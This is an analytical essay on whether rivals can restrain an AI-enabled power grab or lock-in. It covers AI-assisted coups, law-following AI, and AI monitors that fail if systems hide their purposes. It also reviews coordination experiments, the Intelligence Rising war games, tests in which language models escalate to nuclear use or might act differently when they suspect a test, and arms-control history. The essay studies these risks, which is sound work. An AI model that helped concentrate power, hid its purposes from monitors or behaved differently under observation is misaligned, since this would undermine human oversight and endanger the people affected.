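Exclusive access to AI also changes the balance among the generals, since it could raise one of them from 10 to 13 before the others noticed. It removes the reason for Myerson's court because, as Davidson and colleagues note, a successful coup leader could replace even close allies with AI. People who understood this would have good reason not to help, like the weaker general who refuses to join the stronger, but their refusal would matter only while the leader still needed them.

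AI might undermine the peace among the generals even if none grew stronger. They are safe only because no two can trust each other. If two generals could put their forces under an AI system that reliably prevented either from attacking the other, they could safely expel the third. Foreclosure guarantees, which might reassure a rival state, could therefore also make domestic conspiracies easier.

### Machines that refuse, and tools for finding allies

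AI systems could also provide the check that human refusal provides now. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* (2026) observes that accountability rests partly on officials and soldiers who refuse or delay unlawful orders, as some South Korean commanders did in 2024. It supports work on law-following AI, meaning government systems trained to obey the law and not just their instructions. A narrower rule would forbid these systems only from helping to undermine the constitutional order.

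Such systems would not have a coordination problem, because copies of the same system would all refuse the same order. But if their training was bad, they would all obey it. If each of 100 officers independently has a 10% chance of refusing, the chance that none refuses is about 1 in 38,000. If there is a 10% chance that 100 identical systems were all trained to refuse, the chance that none refuses is 90%. Much therefore depends on who decides how the systems behave, and a head of state may have a strong claim to decide. In one scenario from Davidson and colleagues, an army hurriedly buys robots trained to follow both the law and the head of state, and nobody has settled which takes priority. Even a well-meaning designer would have trouble deciding what the systems should do in a constitutional crisis, when courts and ministers disagree about what is legal.

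Buying from several independent suppliers would make it less likely that every system had the same fault. Both Forethought publications also propose limiting how much autonomous force one person can command. Requiring several people to authorise the use of that force would restore something like the two groups in Weingast's model, provided the people who must agree don't all owe their jobs to the ruler.

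AI could also make small steps towards a power grab easier to notice. Forethought points out that AI systems leave records of their work, which other AI systems can search for suspicious behaviour, and suggests sending warnings directly to courts or legislative committees. For the allies in Svolik's model, this would raise *g* while *s* is still high. The monitoring would fail if the ruler controlled the monitors or if the monitored systems had learned to hide their purposes.

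Opponents might also use AI to find one another. A tool could privately ask the ten people in Kuran's first society how many others would have to act before they did. It would find that nine of them could revolt together, and could tell all nine at once, without changing anyone's threshold. The tool would have to hide people's answers from the police and screen out false pledges. An accurate count could also discourage people who had overestimated how many agreed with them. Forethought calls for more work on secure communication and on ways to check who wrote a message, but acknowledges that privacy tools can also shield conspirators. It expects such tools to matter if checks on power erode slowly, but not if someone seizes power suddenly with advanced weapons.

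Davidson and colleagues hope that powerful people will agree on protections now, while none of them knows who would win. This works only while nobody is too confident of winning, and the same is true for rival governments that prefer an open future to a contest with even odds. A leader who became confident would try to remove any protection that one person could remove alone.

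## Experiments and war games on mutual restraint

A stag hunt has two equilibria, so we can't tell from theory alone whether rivals will hold back or race. Economists have paid people to play such games, and more recently researchers have staged AI races as role-playing exercises and used AI models as players. People often manage to hold back together, but much less often in large groups or when nobody knows exactly where the danger begins.

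### Sliding to the bottom

In *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure*, van Huyck, Battalio and Beil (1990) had groups of 14 to 16 students play a stag hunt. In each of ten rounds, every student privately chose a number from 1 to 7 and then learned only the lowest number in the group. A student earned 60 cents, plus 20 cents times the lowest number, minus 10 cents times their own. Each student earned $1.30 if everyone chose 7 and 70 cents if everyone chose 1, but a student who chose 7 when somebody else chose 1 got only 10 cents.

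Any number is an equilibrium if the whole group chooses it. A teaching note from MobLab, a company that runs classroom experiments, describes 7 as the best equilibrium for everyone but the riskiest, and 1 as perfectly safe but wasteful. In the first round, almost a third of the students chose 7 and only 2% chose 1. But one low number cut everybody's earnings, and the others protected themselves by choosing lower numbers. Within a few rounds, the lowest number in every group was 1, and by the tenth round 72% of students chose 1. But when pairs stayed together, 12 of 14 settled on 7.

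Crawford (1991), in *An "Evolutionary" Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil's Experimental Results*, attributes the slide in this game to strategic uncertainty (doubt about what the others will do) and to players gradually adapting to what they see. Greed doesn't explain it, because nobody can gain by exploiting the others. The economist Roberto Weber (2006) found a partial remedy. When he started with two people and slowly added newcomers who knew the group's record, some groups kept choosing high numbers even after growing to 12. An agreement on AI might likewise do better if it began with two or three countries and admitted others later.

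However, the students could always try again in the next round, and a low number never removed anyone from the game. If one actor succeeded in entrenching itself, the others would have no later chance to rebuild trust.

### Paying to avert a shared loss

Manfred Milinski and colleagues (2008) tested whether groups would contribute enough to avoid a shared loss. They gave each member of a six-person group €40, and in each of ten rounds a player could put €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund. If the fund reached €120, everyone kept whatever they had left. If it fell short, all of them lost their savings with a probability they knew in advance. When the probability was 90%, five of ten groups reached the target. At 50% one group did, and at 10% none did.

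A player who gave a fair share of €20 kept €20 if the group succeeded. A player who gave nothing to a group that failed would keep, on average, €4 at the highest risk, €20 at the middle one and €36 at the lowest. Success was clearly worth the contribution only at the highest risk, and even then half the groups failed.

In *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2014) varied how precisely players knew the contribution needed to avoid a loss. They put 500 students in groups of ten. Each student could contribute up to ten chips costing 10 cents each and ten costing €1 each, and every chip contributed paid 5 cents to each member of the group. If the group contributed too few chips, each member lost €15. Students announced non-binding pledges before choosing their contributions. In one version, they knew that the group needed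 150 chips. In the other four, a computer drew the required number at random from a range averaging 150 after the students had chosen.

| Chips needed | Groups that avoided the loss | Students who gave at least what they pledged |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly 150 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | 4 of 10 for certain, and the rest had at least a 30% chance | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | None | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | None | 46% |
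| 100 to 200 | None for certain, though one group reduced the risk by 7% | 18% |

Theory predicts the sharp drop between the second and third rows. Suppose the others have contributed enough to make the group safe. A student who withholds one expensive chip saves 95 cents, net of the 5 cents it would have paid back. If the range is 10 chips wide, withholding the chip adds a 1 in 10 chance of losing €15, an expected cost of €1.50. If the range is 20 chips wide, the expected cost is only 75 cents. The students are therefore in a stag hunt when the range is narrower than about 16 chips and in a prisoner's dilemma when it is wider.

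A 2012 experiment by the same researchers found that uncertainty about the size of the loss did not have this effect. Rivals may therefore be able to cooperate without agreeing on how bad lock-in would be, but they would need a fairly precise idea of what would cause it. Nobody knows how large a lead in AI would be decisive, or which of a ruler's small steps would leave his allies unable to restrain him. However, *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (2025) reports that groups facing an uncertain threshold cooperate more than groups facing no threshold.

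Negotiators could set a clear limit, such as a cap on the computing power used to train a model. Everyone would then know what counts as a breach, but not where the real danger begins, and a government that thought the limit far too cautious would still be tempted to exceed it. Barrett and Dannenberg conclude that countries need to create their own penalties when the threshold for a natural catastrophe is too uncertain to deter them.

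In both experiments failure hurts everyone, as in the shared-disaster models of AI races, so restraint is easier than in a contest for lock-in. The players were also risking a few tens of euros that the experimenters had just given them. People might be more careful with their countries' futures, but they would also be more afraid of trusting a rival.

### Talk, numbers and punishment

Simple messages can help groups cooperate. *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks* used a game like Milinski's with groups of 3, 7 and 11 people, and set the target so that a fair share was half of a player's money in every group size. Groups whose members could tell each other how they felt and what they expected were more likely to succeed, and they kept paying even when they had fallen well behind. Larger groups failed more often, with or without messages. Unequal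 starting wealth also makes the target harder to reach in such games, which is discouraging for rivals of unequal strength.

In Barrett and Dannenberg's experiment, where all groups could make pledges, students nearly always kept them when the target was exact, because anyone who believed the others would pay had good reason to pay too. When the target could fall anywhere in a wide range, even a student who believed every pledge did better by breaking their own, and most students did so in the two widest ranges. Governments that haven't worked out which of these situations they are in could mistake a friendly summit for progress.

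Punishment can sustain cooperation even in a prisoner's dilemma. Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter (2000) had groups of four contribute to a common project over several rounds. Without punishment, contributions fell towards zero. When members could pay to fine one another after seeing what each had given, contributions rose close to the maximum in groups that stayed together. People paid to fine others even in the last round, when they could no longer gain from any improvement in the others' behaviour.

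Later experiments found conditions in which this fails. When Nikos Nikiforakis (2008) let people who had been fined retaliate, participants became much less willing to fine free riders. Benedikt Herrmann and colleagues (2008) ran the game in 16 cities and found that in some of them people often fined the most generous contributors, which cancelled much of the benefit. Retaliation is the more serious problem for preventing lock-in, because a state close to a decisive advantage could retaliate more harshly than any participant in these experiments. Other states would therefore need to punish it early.

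### An AI race in the laboratory

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) studied 338 people who played online in pairs, each as a company. In every round, a player chose Safe development, which moved the company forward one step, or Unsafe development, which moved it one and a half steps and earned more immediately. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each further round. Whoever was ahead at the end won a prize of 100 points, which the players split if they tied.

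Choosing Unsafe development carried the risk of a setback, which wiped out all of a player's earnings but could happen only to a player who won or tied. The risk was proportional to the share of rounds in which that player had chosen Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%. In a race of nine rounds, two players who always chose Safe would finish with 59 points each. Two who always chose Unsafe could expect about 61 points each if the maximum risk was 10%, but only 27 if it was 60% and 7 if it was 90%. Mutual restraint would therefore leave both players better off at the two higher levels. But a player could take the whole prize by choosing Unsafe in just one round against a rival who always chose Safe, which raised the player's expected score to about 99 even at the highest level.

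Fernández Domingos and Han found no significant difference in how often people chose Unsafe when the maximum risk was 90% rather than 60%, though they had predicted that people would choose it less often at 90%. People's general attitude to risk, measured beforehand with a choice of gambles, didn't predict their behaviour either, but the rival's last move did. If a player had just chosen Safe and the race was level, the odds of switching to Unsafe were almost twice as high when the rival had just chosen Unsafe.

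The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker. Players who were ahead were less likely to choose Unsafe after a round in which both had chosen Safe, but this effect was barely significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. When a player had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe rival, the estimated effect was in the opposite direction. Players also tend to fall behind because their rival has been choosing Unsafe, so it is hard to separate the fear of losing from retaliation. Fernández Domingos and Han looked for these patterns only after their original predictions had failed, and they warn against reading them as cause and effect. The result fits the model by Roussel and his co-authors, in which only the leader can risk being cautious, but confirming it would take a new experiment.

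In this experiment, the danger fell on the winner, unlike in a contest for lock-in. People often chose Unsafe even though they were endangering only their own prize, and they would presumably have had even less reason to hold back if the danger had fallen on their rival. The players also could not make agreements or inspect each other, so the experiment did not test whether agreements or inspections would have slowed them down.

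### Forty-three games of Intelligence Rising

War games let players bargain, spy and cheat. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, by Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024), describes 43 games of the role-playing exercise Intelligence Rising that they ran between 2020 and 2024. Most games had 8 to 12 players, in teams representing the American and Chinese governments and technology companies such as Alphabet and Tencent. In each turn the teams negotiated, then committed to actions and research projects, some of them secret. A facilitator decided the outcomes, often using dice.

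Only a few games produced an agreement to slow down or to develop the most advanced AI jointly, though Gruetzemacher and colleagues don't give an exact number. In games with a treaty, the facilitator could secretly ask each party whether it would comply, and made cheating harder if the players had put more work into verification. Usually at least one team with substantial research capacity cheated. Facilitators also offered teams the option to delay the most advanced AI at the last moment because of safety concerns. No team took it, although many players worked on AI risk or were training to do so.

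Some groups did agree to pause earlier in the game, before anyone could build AGI, and these games often ended well. They went best when players recognised the danger early, spent years of game time building trust and then agreed on strict verification. Deals drafted in a hurry near the end usually broke down. A change of American president could also wreck a working agreement. The difference between early and late deals supports the argument from the theory of repeated games that cooperation is hardest once players can see the last round coming.

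In quite a few games, the side losing the race attacked the leader to stop it from deploying its AI. This happened even when the leader had done excellent safety work, because the losers feared that the winner would lock in its own dominance and values. Better control of AI did not reassure them, as one would expect from the commitment problem. Gruetzemacher and colleagues came to think that a good outcome often requires a prior agreement guaranteeing the survival of both democratic and non-democratic governments. They admit they don't know what would stop the winner from breaking it. If the agreement held, it might prevent one power from ruling the world, but it would do so by helping several regimes entrench themselves at home.

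These games are better evidence of how agreements fail than of how often they would fail. The three facilitators designed the exercise, judged the players' actions and interpreted the results, and they had completed records for only 17 of the 43 games. Some of the findings follow from the rules, which gave teams their own conditions for winning and let companies race ahead unless governments acted early. Most players came from Western countries, so their portrayal of the Chinese government as cautious and consistent may reflect an outsider's view. Players also often resisted the idea that a single company could become rich enough to "capture the future", so the games may have explored that route to lock-in less than rivalry between states.

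### AI models as players

Leaders may come to ask AI models for advice about rivals, or let them handle parts of a negotiation, so the models' tendencies could affect whether restraint succeeds. *GT-HarmBench* tested 15 models on 1,535 short scenarios. In one, a defence minister must either accept verifiable limits on autonomous weapons or speed up their deployment, while a rival faces the same choice. Claude Opus 4.5 chose the limits and Grok 4.1 Fast chose to speed up. In the main test, each model played against a copy of itself without communicating, and succeeded if the result was the best for both sides combined.

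| Success rate | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt | Chicken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 15 models | 47% | 57% | 77% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98% | 70% | 92% |
| GPT-5.2 | 59% | 31% | 91% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 18% | 85% | 91% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 2% | 20% | 54% |

The average was 100% in games without any conflict, 80% in games where the two sides only had to pick the same option, and 47% in games where each side also preferred a different option. Across all scenarios it was 61%, and it fell by about six points when different models played each other.

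The stag hunt results are perhaps the most worrying. Defecting in a prisoner's dilemma at least serves a model's own side, but in a stag hunt both sides do best by holding back, provided each trusts the other. GPT-5.2 missed that outcome in more than two thirds of stag hunts. A model that plays this way could, as an adviser, talk a government out of an agreement that both countries wanted.

The wording of a problem also mattered. Adding numerical payoffs to the stories reduced success by about 11 percentage points on average. When the researchers removed the story from the prisoner's dilemmas and left only the numbers, the models defected about 91% of the time. A staff officer who reduced a crisis to a table of numbers for an AI adviser might therefore get more aggressive advice than one who described what would happen to people.

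The researchers then told six of the models they could use various aids to cooperation. A trusted mediator who privately recommended a move to each side raised the overall success rate from 62% to 93%, while binding contracts raised it by only three percentage points. In the game of chicken, head-on clashes rose from 6% of cases to 38% with contracts and 26% with messages, because models often pressed ahead once they read that the other side would give way. Reassuring a rival can be dangerous if the rival takes it as a sign of surrender. The mediator's success is also less encouraging than it looks, because the researchers created the mediator with a few lines of text instructing the models to trust it, whereas real governments would first have to find a mediator they trusted.

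*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) tested models in long crises rather than on a single choice in a short story. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash led rival nuclear powers through 21 simulated crises. Each turn, both sides announced an intention and then secretly chose an action, which didn't have to match it. Their 30 options ran from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war, and small random accidents sometimes made an action more violent than the one the model had chosen.

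Eight of the options were concessions, and no model chose any of them in 329 turns. The mildest action any model took was to return to its starting position, which made up about 7% of choices. Claude crossed the threshold for using tactical nuclear weapons in 86% of its games, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. Full strategic nuclear war was rare. Gemini chose it once, and accidents pushed GPT-5.2 into it twice after it had chosen extreme escalation. Threats more often led the other side to escalate than to back down.

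GPT-5.2 behaved very differently when a crisis had a deadline. Without one, it lost every game and crossed the tactical nuclear threshold in 17% of them. When it knew which turn would be the last, it crossed the threshold in every game and won 75%. Its opponents had learned to expect restraint, and some predicted it again just before GPT-5.2 struck. The model's past restraint was therefore a poor guide to what it would do when there were no future rounds to consider, and the same could be true of a state on the verge of lock-in. But Payne built the deadlines into particular scenarios, so other features of those scenarios may explain part of the change.

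GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash both scored 91% in the chicken scenarios of *GT-HarmBench*, yet both used nuclear weapons in most of Payne's games. *GT-HarmBench* required a single decision in which the potential catastrophe was obvious, while Payne's games were long contests that always ended with a declared winner. A good score on short dilemmas is therefore weak evidence that a model would counsel restraint in a drawn-out rivalry.

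Payne's crises had no human players for comparison. He cites work by Max Lamparth and colleagues (2024) in which language models acted more aggressively than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. Those experts also knew that no one would die. A model may treat a simulated crisis as a game and a crisis as real when it is advising a government, and its written reasoning may not show which it is doing. *GT-HarmBench* found almost no explicit signs that its models suspected a test. Payne and *GT-HarmBench* both used models released in 2025 or earlier, which have since been replaced by newer models that behave differently.

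## The historical record of agreements between rivals

Participants in laboratory experiments and war games risk little more than money or pride. Governments have faced similar choices with their security at stake, and have mostly armed without agreeing on any limits. The few agreements they attempted help show when rivals can both show restraint, although hardly any concerned a prize as large as permanent control.

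### Why arms control is rare

An arms race is expensive and often leaves both sides about as strong, relative to each other, as they were before. They would do better to agree on the same balance of power without paying for the weapons, but they seldom do. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, think the main obstacle is that inspections reveal too much. The usual explanation, that each side fears secret cheating, is incomplete because a country could always prove its honesty by letting inspectors go anywhere. But someone who searches a base for banned missiles also learns how to attack the base. Monitoring therefore has to reveal enough to catch cheating, but not so much that the other side would rather exploit what it has learned than keep the agreement.

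Suppose an agreement is worth 10 to each side. A country that cheats gets 40 if it succeeds and nothing if inspectors catch it in time, so it complies only if the detection rate is at least 75%. Suppose also that the other side could gain more by attacking as inspectors see more, so that an attack is worth 12 times the detection rate. The other side then keeps the agreement only if the rate is below about 83%, so the agreement is stable at any rate between 75% and 83%. If successful cheating were worth 100, the rate would have to be at least 90% to deter it, but the other side would attack at that rate, so no amount of inspection would make the agreement stable.

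Coe and Vaynman prove that if inspections revealed nothing except whether a country was cheating, some deal would always be possible, however great the temptation to cheat. In their model, a country agrees not to arm in return for better terms in its disputes. If it could quickly build a decisive weapon, its rival would have to concede nearly as much as the weapon could have won. Such a deal would save both sides the cost of an arms race without doing much to prevent lock-in.

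Between the world wars, the great powers were able to limit battleships without inspections because a battleship takes years to build and spies could watch the shipyards. They never agreed on limits for armies or aircraft, since a factory that made airliners could switch to bombers. Britain opposed inspections partly because they would have revealed how low its military stocks were, and France might then have stopped relying on British protection.

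In the 1990s Iraq obstructed inspectors even though it had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996. The office that hid those programmes also guarded Saddam Hussein. The United States was trying to overthrow him and had placed spies in the inspection teams. American officials took the obstruction as a sign that he still had something to hide, which contributed to the 2003 invasion.

Better-designed inspections sometimes let rivals verify compliance without revealing too much to each other. In the 1980s the United States proposed "anytime anywhere" inspections to enforce a ban on medium-range missiles, then realised that it could not accept them itself. The 1987 treaty relied on narrower inspections, including a sensor at a missile factory that could identify a banned missile without revealing the design of permitted ones.

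Coe and Vaynman don't count how many attempts at arms control succeeded or failed, so "rare" is a judgement rather than a measured rate, though the arms races they study account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries. It is also hard to tell a real fear of exposure from an excuse. Soviet leaders eventually concluded that their generals opposed inspections largely to hide waste and incompetence. The theory is better at explaining why governments sign agreements than how long they keep them. Germany and Japan abandoned the naval limits in the 1930s after political changes at home, although battleships were as easy to count as before.

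### The Baruch Plan: who disarms first?

In June 1946 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, and it offered to give them up. Bernard Baruch, its representative on a United Nations commission, set out the terms in a speech reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946). An international authority would own or manage all dangerous atomic work and inspect the rest. Inspection would be fairly simple, because any dangerous plant that the authority didn't run would be illegal. Baruch estimated that a country that seized one of the authority's plants could build a bomb within 12 months, or sooner if it had prepared in secret. He therefore wanted swift punishment that no great power could veto.

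The difficulty was the order of the steps. A survey of uranium supplies, including the Soviet Union's, would come near the beginning, but the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its stock only once the controls were working. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) points out that the Americans could have walked away after the survey, having learned a good deal and given up little. Henry Wallace, the American commerce secretary, complained that the Soviet Union held only two cards, the secrecy of its research and of its uranium deposits, and that Washington wanted to see both before deciding whether to keep playing.

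The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, replied with a plan that reversed the order. Countries would destroy all their bombs within three months of the treaty taking effect, punish violations under their own laws, and keep the veto. Under either plan, one side would have been badly exposed if the other had stopped halfway. The commission approved the American version on 30 December 1946, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining (Kihss, 1946, *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0*). The Soviet Union could still veto it in the Security Council, and the plan went no further. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

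An earlier American draft, the Acheson-Lilienthal plan, would have offered a partial remedy by spreading the authority's plants across several countries, so that no one country would be left with all of them if the system collapsed. Even under this plan, the United States would have kept its bombs until the last stage.

Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that a better sequence would have saved the Baruch Plan. Stalin had started a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945 and thought he could catch up without a deal. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* describes cables from November 1946 in which he approved a call for permanent international inspections, but only after the Americans had criticised Soviet proposals for leaving them out. Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would never have given up his own bomb. Many American officials expected their monopoly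 to last for years and saw no urgent need to trade it away.

American behaviour during those four years is also relevant to lock-in, because few countries have had such a good chance to stop a rival from catching up. Several generals wanted to use force before the Soviet Union had the bomb, and even the philosopher Bertrand Russell argued for threatening war. Zaidi and Dafoe give several reasons why the United States didn't attack. The public was tired of war, and some officials thought an unprovoked attack would betray American principles. The country also had only 13 bombs at the end of 1947 and knew little about where to aim them, and the Soviet army could have overrun much of Europe in response. A leader in AI that could win quickly and with few losses would have only the first two reasons to hold back.

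### Antarctica: nothing to gain by going first

By the 1950s seven countries claimed parts of Antarctica, and the claims of Argentina, Britain and Chile overlapped. In 1952 Argentine forces fired over the heads of a British party landing at Hope Bay. The United States and the Soviet Union had made no claims but reserved the right to make them. Each country therefore had some reason to build bases and plant flags before the others did.

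The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 removed much of this reason without requiring any country to give up a claim. Under Article IV, nothing a country does while the treaty is in force can strengthen or weaken a claim, and no country can make a new one, so a government gains no territory by rushing to build a station. In the payoff table for two blocs, this amounts to lowering T, the reward for entrenching alone, until it is no higher than R. Because the treaty froze every position at once, the question that divided Baruch and Gromyko did not arise.

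*The Antarctic Treaty* bans military bases, weapons tests and nuclear explosions, and gives each leading party's observers "complete freedom of access at any time" to every part of the continent. The superpowers refused to allow anything like this at home, but Antarctic research stations contain few military secrets, so the trade-off that Coe and Vaynman describe is mild there. The treaty began with 12 countries, and the Secretariat of the Antarctic Treaty (2023) counts 56.

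The Antarctic Treaty has succeeded for more than sixty years, but the temptation to break it has been small because nobody has found a profitable way to exploit the continent's minerals. When mining began to look possible in the 1980s, governments first negotiated rules that would have allowed it, and banned it only in 1991. Countries still have a motive to build stations, because the treaty gives a vote only to those that do substantial research there. Antarctica shows that rivals can agree to freeze a contest while the stakes are low and nobody is close to winning. Early agreements also did best in the Intelligence Rising war games.

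### Biological weapons: a ban without inspections

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 prohibits countries from developing, producing or stockpiling biological weapons. President Nixon had already ended the American offensive programme in 1969, partly because the United States had nuclear weapons and so had little need for biological ones. The convention has no inspections. A country that suspects another of cheating can complain to the Security Council, but the suspected country may have a veto there.

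The Soviet Union helped draft the convention and began breaking it almost immediately. It created Biopreparat, supposedly a civilian pharmaceutical organisation, as part of a programme that employed tens of thousands of people and worked on anthrax, plague and smallpox. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The government blamed contaminated meat. The Americans suspected the truth, but Western governments didn't grasp the size of the programme until a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin admitted the programme's existence in 1992.

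Without inspections, American restraint also failed to reassure Soviet weapons scientists. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, later wrote that he and his colleagues hadn't believed Nixon's announcement. They could therefore think of their own work as defensive, although it is hard to know how far fear of an American programme drove the Soviet one.

Adding inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention proved very difficult. In 1992 Russia, Britain and the United States agreed to visit one another's laboratories, but the visits ended within a few years amid disputes over access. A longer international negotiation collapsed in 2001, when the United States rejected the draft. American officials argued that inspectors would probably miss a country determined to cheat but might expose the secrets of drug companies and biodefence research. Inspections carry this risk because the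 same tank can grow a vaccine or a weapon, and an inspector has to look closely to tell which.

The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), a critic of arms control, argues that the United States is reluctant to confront cheats and keeps to agreements long after its opponents have stopped. The United States did accuse the Soviet Union of violating the Biological Weapons Convention after the 1979 anthrax outbreak in Sverdlovsk, but it stayed in the convention and did not restart its own offensive programme. It could be patient because Soviet anthrax would not have protected Moscow from nuclear retaliation. The same patience would be disastrous if a hidden breach could lead to lock-in.

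### An agreement to stay vulnerable

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, also signed in 1972, limited defences against missiles. Such defences can help an attacker more than a victim. Suppose each superpower has 2,000 warheads, and a surprise attack would destroy 90% of the other side's. The attacker would then face only 200 warheads in return, and a defence that could stop 190 of them would let 10 through. The same defence would do little for a country that was attacked first, since 1,810 of the 2,000 warheads would get past it. If both sides built such defences, each would have a strong reason to strike first in a crisis.

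The treaty allowed each country two defended sites with 100 interceptors each, and a 1974 protocol reduced this to one site. Under that limit, at least 100 retaliatory warheads in the example would get through even after a successful surprise attack. The two governments had in effect agreed that neither would try to escape the other's retaliation, which makes this the closest of the four cases to an agreement against seeking a decisive strategic advantage.

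The United States and the Soviet Union checked compliance with their arms control agreements mainly by satellite, and promised not to interfere with each other's satellites. Coe and Vaynman find that an attempt to freeze strategic weapons failed in 1964, and that better satellites made the agreements of 1972 possible. In 1983 the Americans spotted a large radar near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia. The 1972 treaty limiting missile defences allowed new early-warning radars only along a country's borders, because one far inland could help direct a nationwide defence. The Soviet government denied wrongdoing for years but admitted the violation in 1989 and agreed to dismantle the radar. Neither side needed a quick answer, because building a working national defence around one radar would have taken many years.

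The two governments had other motives besides keeping each other safe. Maurer (2018), in *The Purposes of Arms Control*, finds that the Nixon administration pursued advantage in the ABM talks as well as stability and disarmament. The two sides also gave up little by limiting missile defences, since the defences of the time worked poorly. The Americans shut down their only site in 1976, within months of completing it, although the treaty let them keep it.

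In December 2001 President George W. Bush gave the six months' notice required by the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, and the United States left in June 2002. He wanted missile defences against smaller states such as North Korea. Russia, much weaker than the Soviet Union had been, called the decision a mistake and dropped a separate treaty on multiple-warhead missiles. The withdrawal fits the theory of commitment problems fairly well, because an agreement between equals ended after one of them had become far stronger. Leaving did not give the United States a decisive advantage. The few dozen long-range interceptors it deployed over the next two decades could not have stopped a large Russian attack, and Russia has since developed weapons designed to evade them.

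### No limits since February 2026

New START, signed in 2010, was the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear forces. It allowed each country 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and up to 18 inspections a year. Inspections stopped during the pandemic in 2020 and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, during its war in Ukraine, but said it would stay within the limits. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026.

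Russia had offered to keep New START's main limits for a time. According to Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* ("How the American 'better' became the enemy of the good", 2026), Washington preferred to seek a better agreement that included China. *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) mentions a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months, a period that ended in August. *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'* (DeCamp, 2026) reports that in late September the Kremlin's spokesman said talks on a replacement should have begun "yesterday" and would take a long time.

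On 19 November the American, Chinese and Russian presidents met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks. Their statement set out no steps towards limits, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) adds that there was no timetable, and that Putin said the declaration would not force countries to comply.

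The old argument about who should cut first has also returned. President Trump said that when he asks China to stop building nuclear weapons, the Chinese ask whether he will cut America's by 2,000, which he called "a hard thing". China has traditionally refused to negotiate until the two larger nuclear powers make deep cuts. The Arms Control Association notes that President Xi didn't repeat this condition before the summit, which may be a small sign of movement. But three-way limits would be harder to design than the earlier two-way ones, because a force large enough to match two rivals combined looks threatening to each one.

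### When two leaders divide the future

Agreements between leading powers can also entrench those powers. Cameron (2020), in *What History Can Teach*, argues that Washington and Moscow used arms control partly to contain challenges to their joint dominance, which they feared might otherwise lead to war.

Spain and Portugal signed a much older agreement, the Treaty of Tordesillas, in June 1494, fifteen months after Columbus returned from the Caribbean. It drew a line down the Atlantic and divided the lands outside Christian Europe between the two kingdoms, which had no map of the Americas and did not consult the people who lived there. The treaty helped to keep the peace between them, but France, England and the Netherlands ignored it once they had the ships. Portuguese settlers in Brazil also pushed far beyond their side of the line. Even so, its effects have lasted for centuries, and Brazilians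 still speak Portuguese while most of their neighbours speak Spanish.

Two leading AI powers could likewise avoid a race by dividing the future between them. Outsiders could resist only if they could catch up, as the French and English did.

### How far the cases apply to lock-in

| Agreement | What a cheat could gain | How others could notice | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan (1946) | A bomb within about a year | International managers in every dangerous plant | Never adopted |
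| Antarctic Treaty (1959) | Very little | Observers anywhere, at any time | Still in force |
| Biological Weapons Convention (1972) | Secret weapons, but no escape from nuclear retaliation | Suspicion, accidents and defectors | One party broke it for almost 20 years |
| ABM Treaty (1972) | A better chance of surviving retaliation, after years of building | Satellites | Lasted 30 years, until one party left |

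As in the repeated games, the success of these agreements depended on whether the other parties could notice a breach and respond in time, not only on whether there were inspectors. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty and the Biological Weapons Convention, both of 1972, provided for no inspectors, yet the first limited its parties for 30 years while the Soviet Union broke the second almost at once. A national missile defence is visible from space long before it is ready, whereas a secret weapons laboratory can look like a vaccine plant. Whether parties to an AI agreement could notice a breach and respond in time depends on what inspectors could learn about computer chips and software, which Zaidi and Dafoe expect to be harder to check than nuclear work.

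Rivals also seem to find it easier to agree not to build something than to give up what they already have. The Antarctic and ABM treaties mainly limited future action, while the Baruch Plan would have required the United States to give up its lead in nuclear weapons. One exception is the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, under which the superpowers destroyed almost 2,700 missiles. But both sides had such missiles to destroy, and both kept thousands of other nuclear weapons.

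Four well-known cases can't establish how often agreements succeed. The record also omits any violation that nobody discovered, and the Soviet germ programme might have stayed hidden for longer if Pasechnik had not defected. It also couldn't include a successful worldwide lock-in, because we would be living under it. The absence of such a severe treaty failure is therefore weak evidence that one couldn't happen.

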